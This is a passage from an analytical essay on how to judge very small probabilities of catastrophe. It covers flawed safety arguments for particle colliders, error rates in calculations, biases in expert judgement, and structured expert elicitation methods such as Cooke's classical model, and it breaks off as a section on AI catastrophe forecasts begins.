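Ord and colleagues divide the possible mistakes into three kinds. The theory is the general science, such as Newton's mechanics. The model applies the theory to a particular case, for example by choosing which planets to include when working out an asteroid's path. The calculation then produces the number. An argument is sound only if all three are good enough for the purpose:

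P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct)

Their example of a failed theory is Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age. In the nineteenth century Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old, which is too low by a factor of more than 100. Nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which produces extra heat inside the Earth. Kelvin's model was also wrong. In 1895 his former assistant John Perry showed that if heat moves more easily deep inside the Earth than near the surface, the same measurements allow an age of billions of years.

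The Castle Bravo test is a clearer case of a failed model. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected it to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT, but it released 15 million. They understood the nuclear physics but had left out reactions involving the lithium-7 in the fuel, which supplied much of the energy. Fallout contaminated inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. Using cautious values for the reactions in the model would not have made up for the reactions it omitted.

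Calculation errors can be very simple. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because software from Lockheed Martin used imperial units where NASA's software was written for metric ones. Other errors stay hidden until conditions become extreme. A standard search routine in the Java programming language contained a bug for nine years before anyone found it, because it caused trouble only with very large lists. This is worrying for catastrophe calculations, which often apply software and formulas far outside their normal range.

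### How often arguments are flawed

There are no reliable statistics on errors in risk calculations, so Ord and colleagues used error rates from other fields. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. Under a statistical model, the estimated rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Since many flawed papers are not retracted, Ord and colleagues treated the retraction rate as a minimum for the rate of serious flaws.

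To estimate how often risk analysts make arithmetic errors, Ord and colleagues looked at hospitals, where a mistake can also kill. Across several studies, staff gave the wrong dose of a drug roughly 1–2% of the time. Ord and colleagues supposed that risk analysts are more careful and have more time, but that their error rate is not many orders of magnitude lower. They considered 1 error in 1,000 simple calculations a reasonable estimate.

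Neither rate transfers very well. The retraction rate depends heavily on how closely people check papers, and it includes fraud as well as mistakes. A nurse on a busy ward has minutes to work out a dose, while the physicists who reviewed the colliders had months. But a dose may take a single multiplication, and a collider bound takes dozens of steps. The borrowed rates make 1 in 1,000 a believable guess for P(not A), but they support 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000 just as well.

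Newer studies have examined specialists' mathematical work, which is closer to risk analysis. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (*To Err Is Human*, 2025) ran an AI checker on 2,500 published papers about AI. It flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper. Depending on where the papers were published, between 24% and 36% contained at least one mistake that might affect the results or mislead a reader. Researchers checked a sample of 316 flagged mistakes and confirmed 83% of them.

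Physicists also make mistakes when they try to write problems with definite answers. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) audited questions that experts had written to test AI systems. They found flaws in 30 of 50 questions on condensed-matter physics and in 86 of 202 physics questions from the well-known test Humanity's Last Exam. The flaws included wrong answers, ambiguous wording and missing assumptions.

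Putting rates this high straight into the formula would be a mistake, because most errors do not overturn a conclusion. Ord and colleagues cite a finding that about 11% of the statistical results sampled from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were flawed, mostly because of rounding and copying errors. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* uses this rate and the retraction rate to suggest that the chance of an error in the LHC's safety assessment is roughly 1 in 10 or 1 in 100, and that this chance largely determines the upper bound on the total risk. This is correct as an upper bound, but a rounding error in a safety report leaves the collider almost exactly as safe as before. Anyone who counts such errors in P(not A) also has to lower P(X | not A), since most of the cases it now covers are harmless.

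More direct evidence comes from having several teams analyse the same risk. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) compares the work of seven European teams that studied one ammonia storage plant. Six of them estimated how often accidents would happen, and their estimates for the rupture of one pipe ranged from 2 in 100 million to 4 in 10,000 per year, a factor of 20,000. The teams made different assumptions about how long the pipe was and how much of the year it was in use, and for some pipes they took different failure rates from the same source.

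After the teams agreed on such details, their estimates for that pipe differed by at most a factor of six. For seven of the eleven accidents, they differed by at most a factor of 50. But for the arm that unloads trucks, the highest estimate was still 14,000 times the lowest, because one team had included causes whose probabilities it could only guess. The teams did much better at ranking the accidents, and nearly all agreed on which were most and least likely.

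Lauridsen and colleagues also mention an earlier exercise in which each team's error range was much narrower than the spread between teams. A published range may therefore leave out a large part of the uncertainty, as the Lewis Committee had found with the *Reactor Safety Study*. Standard methods can reduce the spread, but analysts who follow the same handbook will agree even if it is wrong. In a Dutch exercise, *Benchmark risk analysis models*, five sets of tools gave results within about a factor of ten, with larger differences where the official handbooks were less clear.

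### The formula applied to colliders

Dar and his colleagues needed about 30 steps to reach their bound of 2 in a billion per year for a strangelet disaster at RHIC. Ord and colleagues supposed that each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error. The chance of at least one error is then

1 − 0.9999³⁰ ≈ 0.003

or 0.3%, which is more than a million times the bound. This does not mean that RHIC had a 0.3% chance of destroying the Earth, because a mistake in an argument for safety does not make a machine dangerous. But to take the bound at face value, a reader would have to believe that even if the argument is wrong, the yearly chance of disaster is below about 1 in 1.5 million.

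For the LHC, Ord and colleagues worked out how reliable the safety case would need to be. Let L be the largest number of expected deaths that society would accept from running the machine. Destroying the Earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive, so 6.5 billion × P(X) must be no more than L. The second term of the formula is only part of P(X), so it has to meet the same limit:

P(X | not A) × P(not A) ≤ 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ × L

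If L is 1,000, the product on the left must be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Suppose that only 1 in 10,000 arguments as good as this one contains a serious error. Then P(X | not A) must be below

1.5 × 10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻⁴ = 0.0015

or 0.15%. If the error rate is 1 in 1,000, it must be below 0.015%. Ord and colleagues thought it too bold to assume such low values without a further argument, and concluded that the safety report should not be the last word.

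Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵ per year is far stricter. Even with an error rate of 1 in 10,000, P(X | not A) would have to be below 1 in 100 billion to meet it, and it is hard to imagine how anyone could establish that.

Ord and colleagues may have been too pessimistic about the 0.15%. For a disaster to happen, gravity would have to become much stronger at tiny distances, and black holes would then have to form, fail to evaporate and grow quickly. If physicists have misunderstood the theory behind the safety argument, they may equally have misunderstood the theory that suggested black holes could form. This is a reasonable argument that P(X | not A) is low, but it doesn't establish a specific value.

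The history of collider safety gives some evidence about both unknowns. By 2001 physicists could no longer argue that the LHC was too weak to make black holes. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* recounts that CERN's 2003 safety report then relied on the theory that black holes evaporate, until a pioneer of that theory questioned it in 2004 and CERN commissioned new work. RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out the selection effect in its safety case, and Kent soon found a mistake in their correction. Given this record, 1 in 10,000 looks far too low for the chance of a significant flaw.

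Each time physicists repaired the argument, they still concluded that the collider was safe. That is some evidence that P(X | not A) is small, because if the collider were dangerous, at least one of the repairs would probably have failed. The evidence would be stronger if the physicists had been less sure of the answer beforehand.

### Four objections

Allowing for errors should raise the estimate when the calculated probability is very small, as in the cases Ord and colleagues had in mind. If analysts put a risk at one in a billion, the true value can be lower by at most one in a billion, but it can be higher by almost 1. For moderate probabilities, allowing for errors could reasonably leave the estimate where it was, since the true risk may also be lower than the calculated one. The Lewis Committee found mistakes in both directions in the *Reactor Safety Study*.

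Another objection is that following the formula would rule out almost every action, since nobody can be certain that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, so holding on to it seems just as likely to destroy the world as dropping it, and the two possibilities cancel out.

The reply works for pencils, and it also shows what was wrong with a popular defence of the LHC. The physicist Nima Arkani-Hamed told *The New York Times* that there was a minuscule chance the collider "might make dragons that might eat us up". His point was that quantum mechanics gives almost any event some tiny probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* calls this a straw man, because the critics feared black holes that, according to published theories, the machine might produce. Leaving the LHC switched off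 could not produce those black holes, so the possibilities do not cancel.

The reply is less helpful when the proposed mechanism is merely very far-fetched. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging. If tiny probabilities count, a person could block nearly any activity by claiming that it might cause a big enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the problem is irrelevant to AI because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. The problem remains for colliders, where people still have to judge which mechanisms to take seriously.

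Ord and colleagues' own argument could be flawed too. They accept this and test what difference it makes. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take the reported one in a billion at face value. The combined estimate is

0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷

which is still a hundred times the reported figure. This is a good reply, because even someone who mostly rejects their reasoning has to make a large correction.

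The objection that does the most damage is that P(X | not A) is only a guess. In the original example the reported risk was one in a billion and the argument had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. The answer then depends almost entirely on the guess:

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |

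Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what this value is for the LHC, so their one in a million is an illustration, not a better estimate of any actual risk. But accepting the one in a billion also requires a guess that the second term is too small to matter.

Every very small calculated probability thus depends on a judgement about the calculation's own reliability. A physicist who reports one in a billion without allowing for error in the calculation has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that the probability of the calculation being wrong and the catastrophe happening, P(X | not A) × P(not A), is well below one in a billion. Nothing in the calculation supports that assumption, so in this respect the number is an expert estimate, even if others can check every step.

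### Confidence inside and outside an argument

*Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2010), describes an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. That figure is the confidence inside the argument. A sensible reader will be less confident, because the programmers may have made a mistake or someone may have swapped the candidates' names. If the reader would put the incumbent's chance at 50% without the model, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the model is worthless, their confidence outside the argument should be about 99.5%.

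The chance that a safety argument is flawed limits how far it can lower an estimate of risk. Someone who is 99% sure that the argument is sound can use it to reduce their estimate by a factor of at most 100. If they would otherwise have put the chance of a collider disaster at one in a million, their estimate cannot fall below one in 100 million, however small the probability calculated in the argument.

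As part of the astrophysical case for the LHC's safety, Mangano said in a 2008 talk that if dangerous black holes were possible, a certain white dwarf would have had less than a 10⁻⁴⁰ chance of surviving. This figure is correct only if physicists understand white dwarfs and cosmic rays well enough, and the chance that they don't is far larger than 10⁻⁴⁰.

It can be reasonable to believe in a probability below, say, one in a million. In a fair lottery with a billion tickets and one winner, each ticket has a one in a billion chance. If every ticket holder raised this to one in a million to allow for errors, their probabilities would add up to 1,000, when they can't add up to more than 1. The lottery might be rigged, as Alexander says, but without any reason to think it is rigged in favour of a particular ticket holder, that possibility does not raise that person's chance.

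Before reading any argument, someone who knows only that a lottery has a billion tickets already gives Bob a one in a billion chance of winning, and a mistake about how the draw works is as likely to raise his chance as to lower it. But people reach a one in a billion probability of a collider disaster only through a series of physics arguments, and if one of those is wrong, they have to go back to a larger number.

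### Reducing the chance of error

A second argument helps most when it is independent of the first. Two arguments can share a mistake, just as two reactor pumps can share a power supply, and the chance that both are wrong is then much higher than the product of their error rates. Giddings and Mangano wrote every layer of their argument about black holes themselves, so they could have made the same mistake in more than one layer.

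Ord and colleagues think the most effective way to remove errors from a calculation is probably to have other people repeat it independently. For example, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 50 unpublished research problems collected from physicists, along with the physicists' own answers. GPT-6 Astra seemed at first to get several problems wrong. When the physicists rechecked their own solutions to these problems, they found and corrected subtle errors, and Astra's answers turned out to be right.

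Reviewing someone else's work seems less reliable than redoing it. In 2007 one of the LHC's magnets failed violently during a test because of a design error that four engineering reviews had missed. The director of Fermilab, the American laboratory that had built the magnet, said his colleagues were "dumbfounded" to have missed "some very simple balance of forces".

Adding reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to eleven AI systems. The best system found 71 and all of them together found 93, leaving 7 that every system missed. Running the same model again found nothing new. If the systems had missed errors independently, the chance of all eleven missing a particular error would have been about 1 in 6,500.

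Going from one AI reviewer to eleven reduced the number of missed errors only from 29 to 7. Ord and colleagues' claim that checks of this sort could often reduce the chance of error by several orders of magnitude therefore looks optimistic. All seven remaining errors were places where Litvak had deleted something, such as a statement that the researchers had reported every measure they used. This resembles the error at Castle Bravo, where the reaction that mattered was missing from the model.

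A red team may be better at finding what is missing. Ord and colleagues suggest that one group try to assess the risk objectively while another, the red team, tries to show that the danger is real, with several rounds of criticism between them. The LHC had something like this only by accident, when the astrophysicist Rainer Plaga published a paper arguing that dangerous black holes could not be ruled out. Giddings and Mangano answered some of his points in the days before collisions were due to begin. An official red team could have started years earlier and insisted on a reply to his other points.

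A method is also easier to check if it predicts smaller, more common accidents, because these can show that it is wrong before a catastrophe does. The ammonia teams' estimates for pipe failures differed by a factor of thousands, and records from enough similar pipes would show which were badly wrong. The test is weaker if the largest accidents happen in a different way from the small ones. Engineers could not have learned how often a tsunami would disable all the pumps at once from years of data on pumps that failed one at a time.

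## Turning expert judgement into a number

Too few tsunamis are on record to show how often one would flood every pump at a nuclear plant, so analysts have to ask experts. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission simply polled reactor specialists. Expert elicitation is a more careful, structured procedure for obtaining experts' probabilities and combining them.

### When experts judge probabilities well

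Weather forecasters are the best example of good calibration. When they give a 70% chance of rain, it rains on roughly 70% of those days. For some kinds of weather, forecasters at the US National Weather Service have outperformed the statistical methods available to them.

Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, explain this success by the conditions of the job. Forecasters have a lot of relevant data and a theory of how weather works. They state probabilities every day and soon find out whether it rained. Their forecasts also have no effect on the rain. By contrast, a waiter who neglects some customers because he expects a poor tip from them will probably get one and feel that he judged them correctly.

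Experience does not make people good judges of frequency unless they pay attention to the results. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week but have no reason to keep track of them, and in one experiment they judged the frequencies of different hands no better than people who had never dealt.

Political experts work in much worse conditions. Every crisis is different, the outcome may take years to arrive, and an expert whose forecast fails can say that it nearly came true. Starting in the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. On average they did little better than chance, and worse than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue.

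Technological catastrophes are harder still to judge, because there may be no outcomes to learn from. Wright and colleagues reviewed nine studies that compared experts' judgements of risk with the public's, and found little evidence that the experts were more accurate. Nine studies are too few to show that experts are no better, but the finding is a reason not to assume that they are better.

Where there is no feedback, Wright and colleagues advise analysts to at least make sure that an expert's probabilities are coherent. They acknowledge that this is a weak safeguard. In their earlier experiments, people whose probabilities were more coherent were not better calibrated.

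### Biases that experiments have measured

The most consistent finding is overconfidence. Yudkowsky, in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, describes an experiment in which people answered general-knowledge questions with ranges they were 98% sure contained the right answer. About 20 of the 1,000 answers should have fallen outside the ranges, but 426 did. In a second experiment, researchers explained overconfidence to people and showed them their own scores, which reduced the misses from 34% to 19%, still far above the expected 2%.

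Specialists make the same mistake in their own fields. Researchers asked seven internationally known engineers for a range that had a 50% chance of containing the height at which an embankment would make the clay under it give way. None of the seven ranges contained the actual height. If the engineers were well calibrated and their errors were independent, this would happen once in 128 times, though they were all predicting the same embankment and may have shared a mistake. In another study, doctors examined 1,531 patients with coughs and estimated the probability that each had pneumonia. Their estimates averaged 88% for the patients they thought most likely to have it, but fewer than 20% of those patients did.

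Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to whatever number comes first, even an irrelevant one. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25% when the wheel stopped at a low number and 45% when it stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

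When experts estimate a risk, their own best guess can act as an anchor. If they give the best guess first and the upper and lower limits afterwards, they tend to move outwards from the guess only until the numbers begin to sound unlikely, which leaves the limits too close to it. According to Yudkowsky, the *Reactor Safety Study* asked its experts in this order.

People also judge an event as more frequent if examples come to mind easily. In a study of causes of death, people overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They thought that accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease killed about 16 times as many, and that murder killed more people than diabetes. Their errors closely followed how much space newspapers gave to each cause. The same habit can lead people to underestimate the chance of a catastrophe. Goodwin and Wright point out in *The limits of forecasting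 methods in anticipating rare events* that people may treat something that has never happened as having almost no chance of happening.

### How an elicitation works

The first step is to write a question that has only one meaning. "How likely is serious flooding at the plant?" is a poor question because experts may make different assumptions about what counts as serious, what period is covered and what defences are in place. A better version is "If the plant stood for 10,000 years with its present sea wall and today's climate, in how many of those years would sea water reach the backup generators?" Nobody can run this experiment, but the experts would all be estimating the same quantity.

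Adding detail to a question can raise the probability that experts give. At a forecasting congress in the early 1980s, one group of professional analysts estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, though two events together can never be more likely than one of them alone.

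According to *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018), analysts test the questions on a few people, train the experts in expressing beliefs as probabilities, interview them, and show them what their answers imply so that they can correct anything they did not mean. The analysts then study the answers and document the whole process, ideally with each expert's reasons. The form of the answer also affects calibration. When Wright and two colleagues had 36 students forecast events such as a fall in the pound, 29 were better calibrated with probabilities than with odds.

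There are several ways to combine individual estimates into a group estimate. In the Delphi method, experts give their estimates and reasons, usually anonymously. A coordinator shares these with the group, and the experts may then revise their estimates, often over several rounds. Anonymity lets them disagree with a famous colleague without doing so publicly. The estimates usually move closer together, but some experts may just be giving way to the majority.

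The Sheffield method relies on open discussion. Experts first write down their own judgements, then meet with a trained facilitator and agree on one probability distribution. The facilitator asks what an impartial observer who had heard the whole discussion could reasonably believe, so the experts do not have to share the same belief. The group has argued over the result, but a forceful speaker or a weak facilitator can distort it.

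The IDEA protocol (for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) combines features of both. Each expert privately gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and a probability that the truth lies between the two limits. Asking for the limits first reduces anchoring. The experts then compare answers and discuss their reasons. Each makes a second estimate in private, and the analyst combines these mathematically without asking the experts to agree.

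IDEA seems the best compromise of the three for a disputed risk, since it lets experts correct one another's factual errors without pressing them to agree. But discussion can't give experts knowledge that none of them has. If they all hold the same false theory of how an accident would start, they will exchange reasons based on it and become more confident in it.

### Cooke's classical model

Discussion does not show which experts judge probabilities well. In the 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician based in the Netherlands, and his colleagues proposed testing the experts with a method now called the classical model.

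Experts answer two kinds of question. Target questions are the ones the analysts need answered. Seed questions come from the same field, but the analysts already know the answers or will learn them soon. General-knowledge questions can't be used as seed questions, because experts have no advantage on them and scores on them don't predict how experts perform in their own field. For each question, an expert gives three values that he or she thinks the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

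These three numbers divide the possible values into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers should fall into them in the proportions

p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)

Let s be the proportions in which the answers to the n seed questions actually fell. The mismatch between the two is

I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ × ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

where the sum runs over the four intervals and an empty interval adds nothing. It is zero if the proportions match exactly. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by bad luck, have a mismatch at least this large:

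calibration score = 1 − F(2n × I(s, p))

Here F is the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard way to calculate how large a mismatch chance alone would produce. It is only a rough approximation with the usual ten or so seed questions, so the score can distinguish good experts from bad ones but not from slightly better ones.

Suppose a cautious expert answers ten seed questions and the true values fall into the four intervals 1, 4, 4 and 1 times. The formula gives a calibration score of 0.83. For a bold expert the counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3, so six of the ten true values lie outside ranges that should have contained about nine. The bold expert's score is 0.0018.

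Calibration alone would reward experts for giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score. For each question, the analyst sets up a background range slightly wider than all the experts' answers and treats every value in it as equally likely. If rᵢ is the share of this range covered by the expert's interval i, then

information score = Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

averaged over the questions. Suppose the background range runs from 0 to 100. The cautious expert typically gives 20, 50 and 80 and scores 0.23, while the bold one gives 35, 50 and 65 and scores 0.79.

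An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, provided that the calibration score reaches a cut-off, α:

weight = calibration score × information score, if the calibration score is at least α, and 0 otherwise

The cautious expert's product is 0.83 × 0.23 ≈ 0.19, and the bold one's is 0.0018 × 0.79 ≈ 0.0014. Even without the cut-off, the cautious expert would get more than 99% of the total weight. This is intentional. Information scores within a panel usually differ by a factor of about three and calibration scores by factors of thousands, so an expert cannot make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges.

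The cut-off makes the weighting a proper scoring rule in the long run, so over many questions experts maximise their expected weight by stating what they really believe. The theory requires a cut-off but does not determine its value. Analysts normally choose the value that gives the combined answer the best score on the seed questions. They then take a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions for each target question.

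One team used the model to estimate how much harm species brought in by ships had done to North America's Great Lakes. Nobody could observe the lakes as they would have been without ships from the ocean, so the team asked nine specialists 41 target questions about such things as fish catches. The 13 seed questions included catches in 2006, which government agencies had not yet published. The specialists' calibration scores ranged from about one in a billion to 0.45. The model gave weight to only two of the nine, and their combination scored 0.93, compared with 0.044 for an equal-weight average of the whole panel. The two methods gave similar central estimates, but the equal-weight ranges were on average 34% wider.

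Experts usually score poorly. Across 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, Colson and Cooke found that only 87 of about 320 experts had a calibration score above 0.05, the level below which statisticians conventionally reject a hypothesis. In the few studies that asked experts to rate one another, the ratings were related to experience and publications but not to performance, so peer ratings are no substitute for testing.

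### Do the weights work on new questions?

In all but one of those 33 studies, performance weights had a better combined score (calibration times information) than equal weights on the seed questions. The comparison is unfair, because the analysts had used the same questions to set the weights. The target questions would provide a fair test, but their answers rarely become known.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, therefore set the weights using 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of performance weights doing better in at least 26 studies would be about 1 in 1,000. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty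 quantification and weighting*, extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42.

The advantage of performance weights shrinks on new questions. In the 33 studies, their combined score was 3.4 times that of equal weights on the questions used to set the weights, but only 1.4 times on the questions held back. In the larger set of studies, performance weights had a lower average calibration score on new questions than equal weights, at 0.43 against 0.54. They still had the higher combined score because their ranges were much narrower.

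This is a good trade for a fishing budget. A perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5, so neither score is bad, and a narrower range is more useful. The trade is less attractive for a catastrophe, because the danger may lie in the extreme values that a narrower range leaves out. Someone who mainly wants to avoid ruling out a disaster by mistake has a reason to prefer equal weights.

Earlier tests were less favourable. Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but none when they extended the set to 40.

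Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%, and the coin then lands heads and tails equally often. A simple scheme that weights experts by how well they predicted the tosses would weight both equally, and their combined estimate would be the correct 50%. If an analyst removes one tail, the expert who favoured heads gets four times the other's weight, and the combined estimate gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. Removing a head causes the opposite error.

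This is a good objection to the one-at-a-time test, but with ten seed questions, the 80% test leaves only two for checking. It therefore shows very little about any single study, and the case for performance weights depends on pooling many. In one study, equal weights did better however the questions were split. Cooke also co-wrote both papers that report the favourable results. An earlier analysis led by Justin Eggstaff, using mostly older studies, found that performance weights did better in 45 of 62. The data are public, so others can repeat the work.

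Another criticism is that differences between experts may be due to luck. An expert might score badly because of a tiring day or an unfortunate choice of seed questions, and weights based on such scores would not help with the target questions. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers within each panel 1,000 times, giving each imaginary expert a random real expert's answer to each question. The real panel's average calibration score was in the top 5% of the shuffled scores in 20 of the 49 studies, whereas noise alone would produce about two or three. They estimate that noise might be enough to explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

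Some experts are therefore consistently better than others, at least across the seed questions, but a whole panel can still err in the same direction. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, looked at 20 ice-sheet specialists answering 16 seed questions and recorded where each true value fell in each specialist's distribution. The choice of question explained 55% of the variation in these positions, and the choice of expert only 2%. This doesn't contradict the differences in calibration, since someone who misses equally often on both sides looks average by this measure. On some questions, nearly everyone's estimate was too low, and weighting the experts differently can't correct an error they all share.

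### How the combining rule changes the answer

Suppose three experts put the yearly chance of an accident at 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. The arithmetic mean adds them up and divides by three:

(0.01 + 0.0001 + 0.000001) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.0034

or about 1 in 300. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the cube root:

(0.01 × 0.0001 × 0.000001)^(1/3) = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000. The experts have not changed their minds, but one answer is more than 30 times the other.

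The arithmetic mean makes sense if the three experts hold rival theories, one of which is right, and there is no reason to favour any of them. Each theory then has a one in three chance of being true, and the overall probability is the average of the probabilities they imply, by the same reasoning as in the formula for argument failure. The average is always at least a third of the highest estimate, however low the other two are. This is reasonable if the expert who gave the highest estimate may have noticed something the others missed, but not if that expert was merely careless.

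The geometric mean makes sense if the experts are all estimating the same thing from similar evidence, and each is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. Engineers estimating the failure rate of one type of pipe might fit this description. Supporters of the method also point out that when all the experts learn the same new fact, the analyst gets the same result by combining their updated estimates as by updating the combined estimate. Larger probabilities require an adjustment. If two experts give an event chances of 1% and 99%, the geometric mean is about 10% that it will happen and about 10% that it won't, so the analyst has to rescale the two figures to add up to 100%.

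The geometric mean is very sensitive to extremely small estimates, which is a serious drawback for catastrophes. If the most optimistic of the three experts had said one in a trillion instead of one in a million, the geometric mean would fall from 1 in 10,000 to one in a million, while the arithmetic mean would hardly change. An expert who said "impossible" would bring the geometric mean to zero. The arithmetic mean is therefore the safer default when experts disagree about how a disaster could happen. The *Reactor Safety Study* used a geometric average for the control rods, which the Lewis Committee ridiculed. That choice looks wrong because the two limits it averaged came from rival assumptions about whether the rods would fail together.

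When experts give ranges instead of single probabilities, averaging the ends of their ranges can also mislead. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, a range that both experts think is almost certainly wrong. Averaging their whole probability distributions keeps both possibilities. Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies and found that averaging the ends failed a standard test of calibration in 18 of them, while averaging the whole distributions with equal weights failed in one.

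Averaging experts' best guesses can also give an inaccurate estimate. In a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The correct number was 200. The experts' central estimates averaged 533, but the midpoint of their combined distributions was close to 200. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that experts' errors appear to include misses so extreme that the average may never converge, however many experts are asked.

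### One-in-a-million events

The seed questions in these studies concern ordinary quantities, such as fish catches and contaminated meat. They can test whether the truth falls outside an expert's 90% range about one time in ten, but not whether events the expert calls one in a million happen that often, because that would take millions of such judgements. Goodwin and Wright likewise argue that there is too little data on rare events to measure how well anyone is calibrated on them.

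People who are well calibrated at modest odds may not be at extreme ones. In an experiment that Yudkowsky describes, people judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. They were reasonably well calibrated up to odds of about 3 to 1. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right only 73% of the time. At a million to one or more, they were right only 90% of the time, an error rate about 100,000 times what they had claimed. Seed questions that tested these people only at modest odds would have made them look reliable.

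Yudkowsky suggests treating an expert's "million to one" as about 20 to 1, unless it comes from good data or a precise, well-tested model. He warns that the conversion is not exact, and it is too crude for most catastrophes. People in the experiment chose between two answers, so they could be right half the time by guessing, while most imagined disasters start out much less likely than 50%. But the experiment is a good reason not to take a one in a million judgement at face value.

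Defenders of the classical model reply that a seed question should resemble the target question as closely as possible. Colson and Cooke accept that people in the field will reject the weights if they don't believe the seed questions test the right skill. Their ideal target is something scientists could measure in principle but not in practice, such as the toxicity of a new chemical in humans. They also cite the view that predictive expertise may not exist when an outcome depends heavily on human behaviour, which would exclude questions such as the chance of a nuclear war. The shuffling test partly supports the defenders because it shows that skill carries over from one seed question to another, but it doesn't show that skill carries over to events a hundred thousand times rarer.

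Seed questions seem easier to defend as a way to screen out unreliable experts, even if they can't prove that the rest are reliable. An engineer whose 90% ranges for ordinary floods usually miss the true value is unlikely to be reliable on a flood that comes once in 100,000 years, while an engineer who does well on ordinary floods might be.

Analysts can also ask experts about wave heights, the strength of the sea wall and the chance that a flooded pump keeps running, and combine the answers in a fault tree. The experts then do not have to estimate the tiny probability of the whole accident directly. Each question is closer to something they know, and some of the answers may be testable. But the result is not necessarily better. When Wright and two colleagues had people judge simple probabilities and combined them mathematically, the results were no better calibrated than direct judgements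 of the overall probability.

### Telling a documented elicitation from a bare guess

Martin Rees's estimate of a 50% chance that civilisation survives and the Great Lakes team's estimate of $138 million a year in damage both rest on judgement, but only the Great Lakes figure comes with a record that others can check. A reader can look up what the team asked its nine experts to estimate, how it chose them, how well they did on 13 questions with known answers, and how it combined their views. Replacing the weights given to the experts with equal ones hardly changes the central estimates.

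Beard and colleagues want researchers to use Delphi and structured elicitation more often for threats to humanity's survival, and others have since tried versions of this for AI. Seed questions will be of limited help for such threats, so the experts' written reasons matter more. If one expert says 1 in 100 because the backup generators stand below sea level, and another says 1 in 1,000,000 because they assume the generators are on the roof, someone can check where the generators are.

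## Expert forecasts of AI catastrophe and what a track record can show

Most published probabilities of an AI catastrophe come from asking people for estimates. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, wrote on X that the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade was above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Hubinger has inside knowledge of the technology, but his post gives readers as little to check as Martin Rees's 50% estimate did. Surveys and tournaments put the same question to many people under known conditions, which outsiders can at least examine.

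### Surveys of AI researchers

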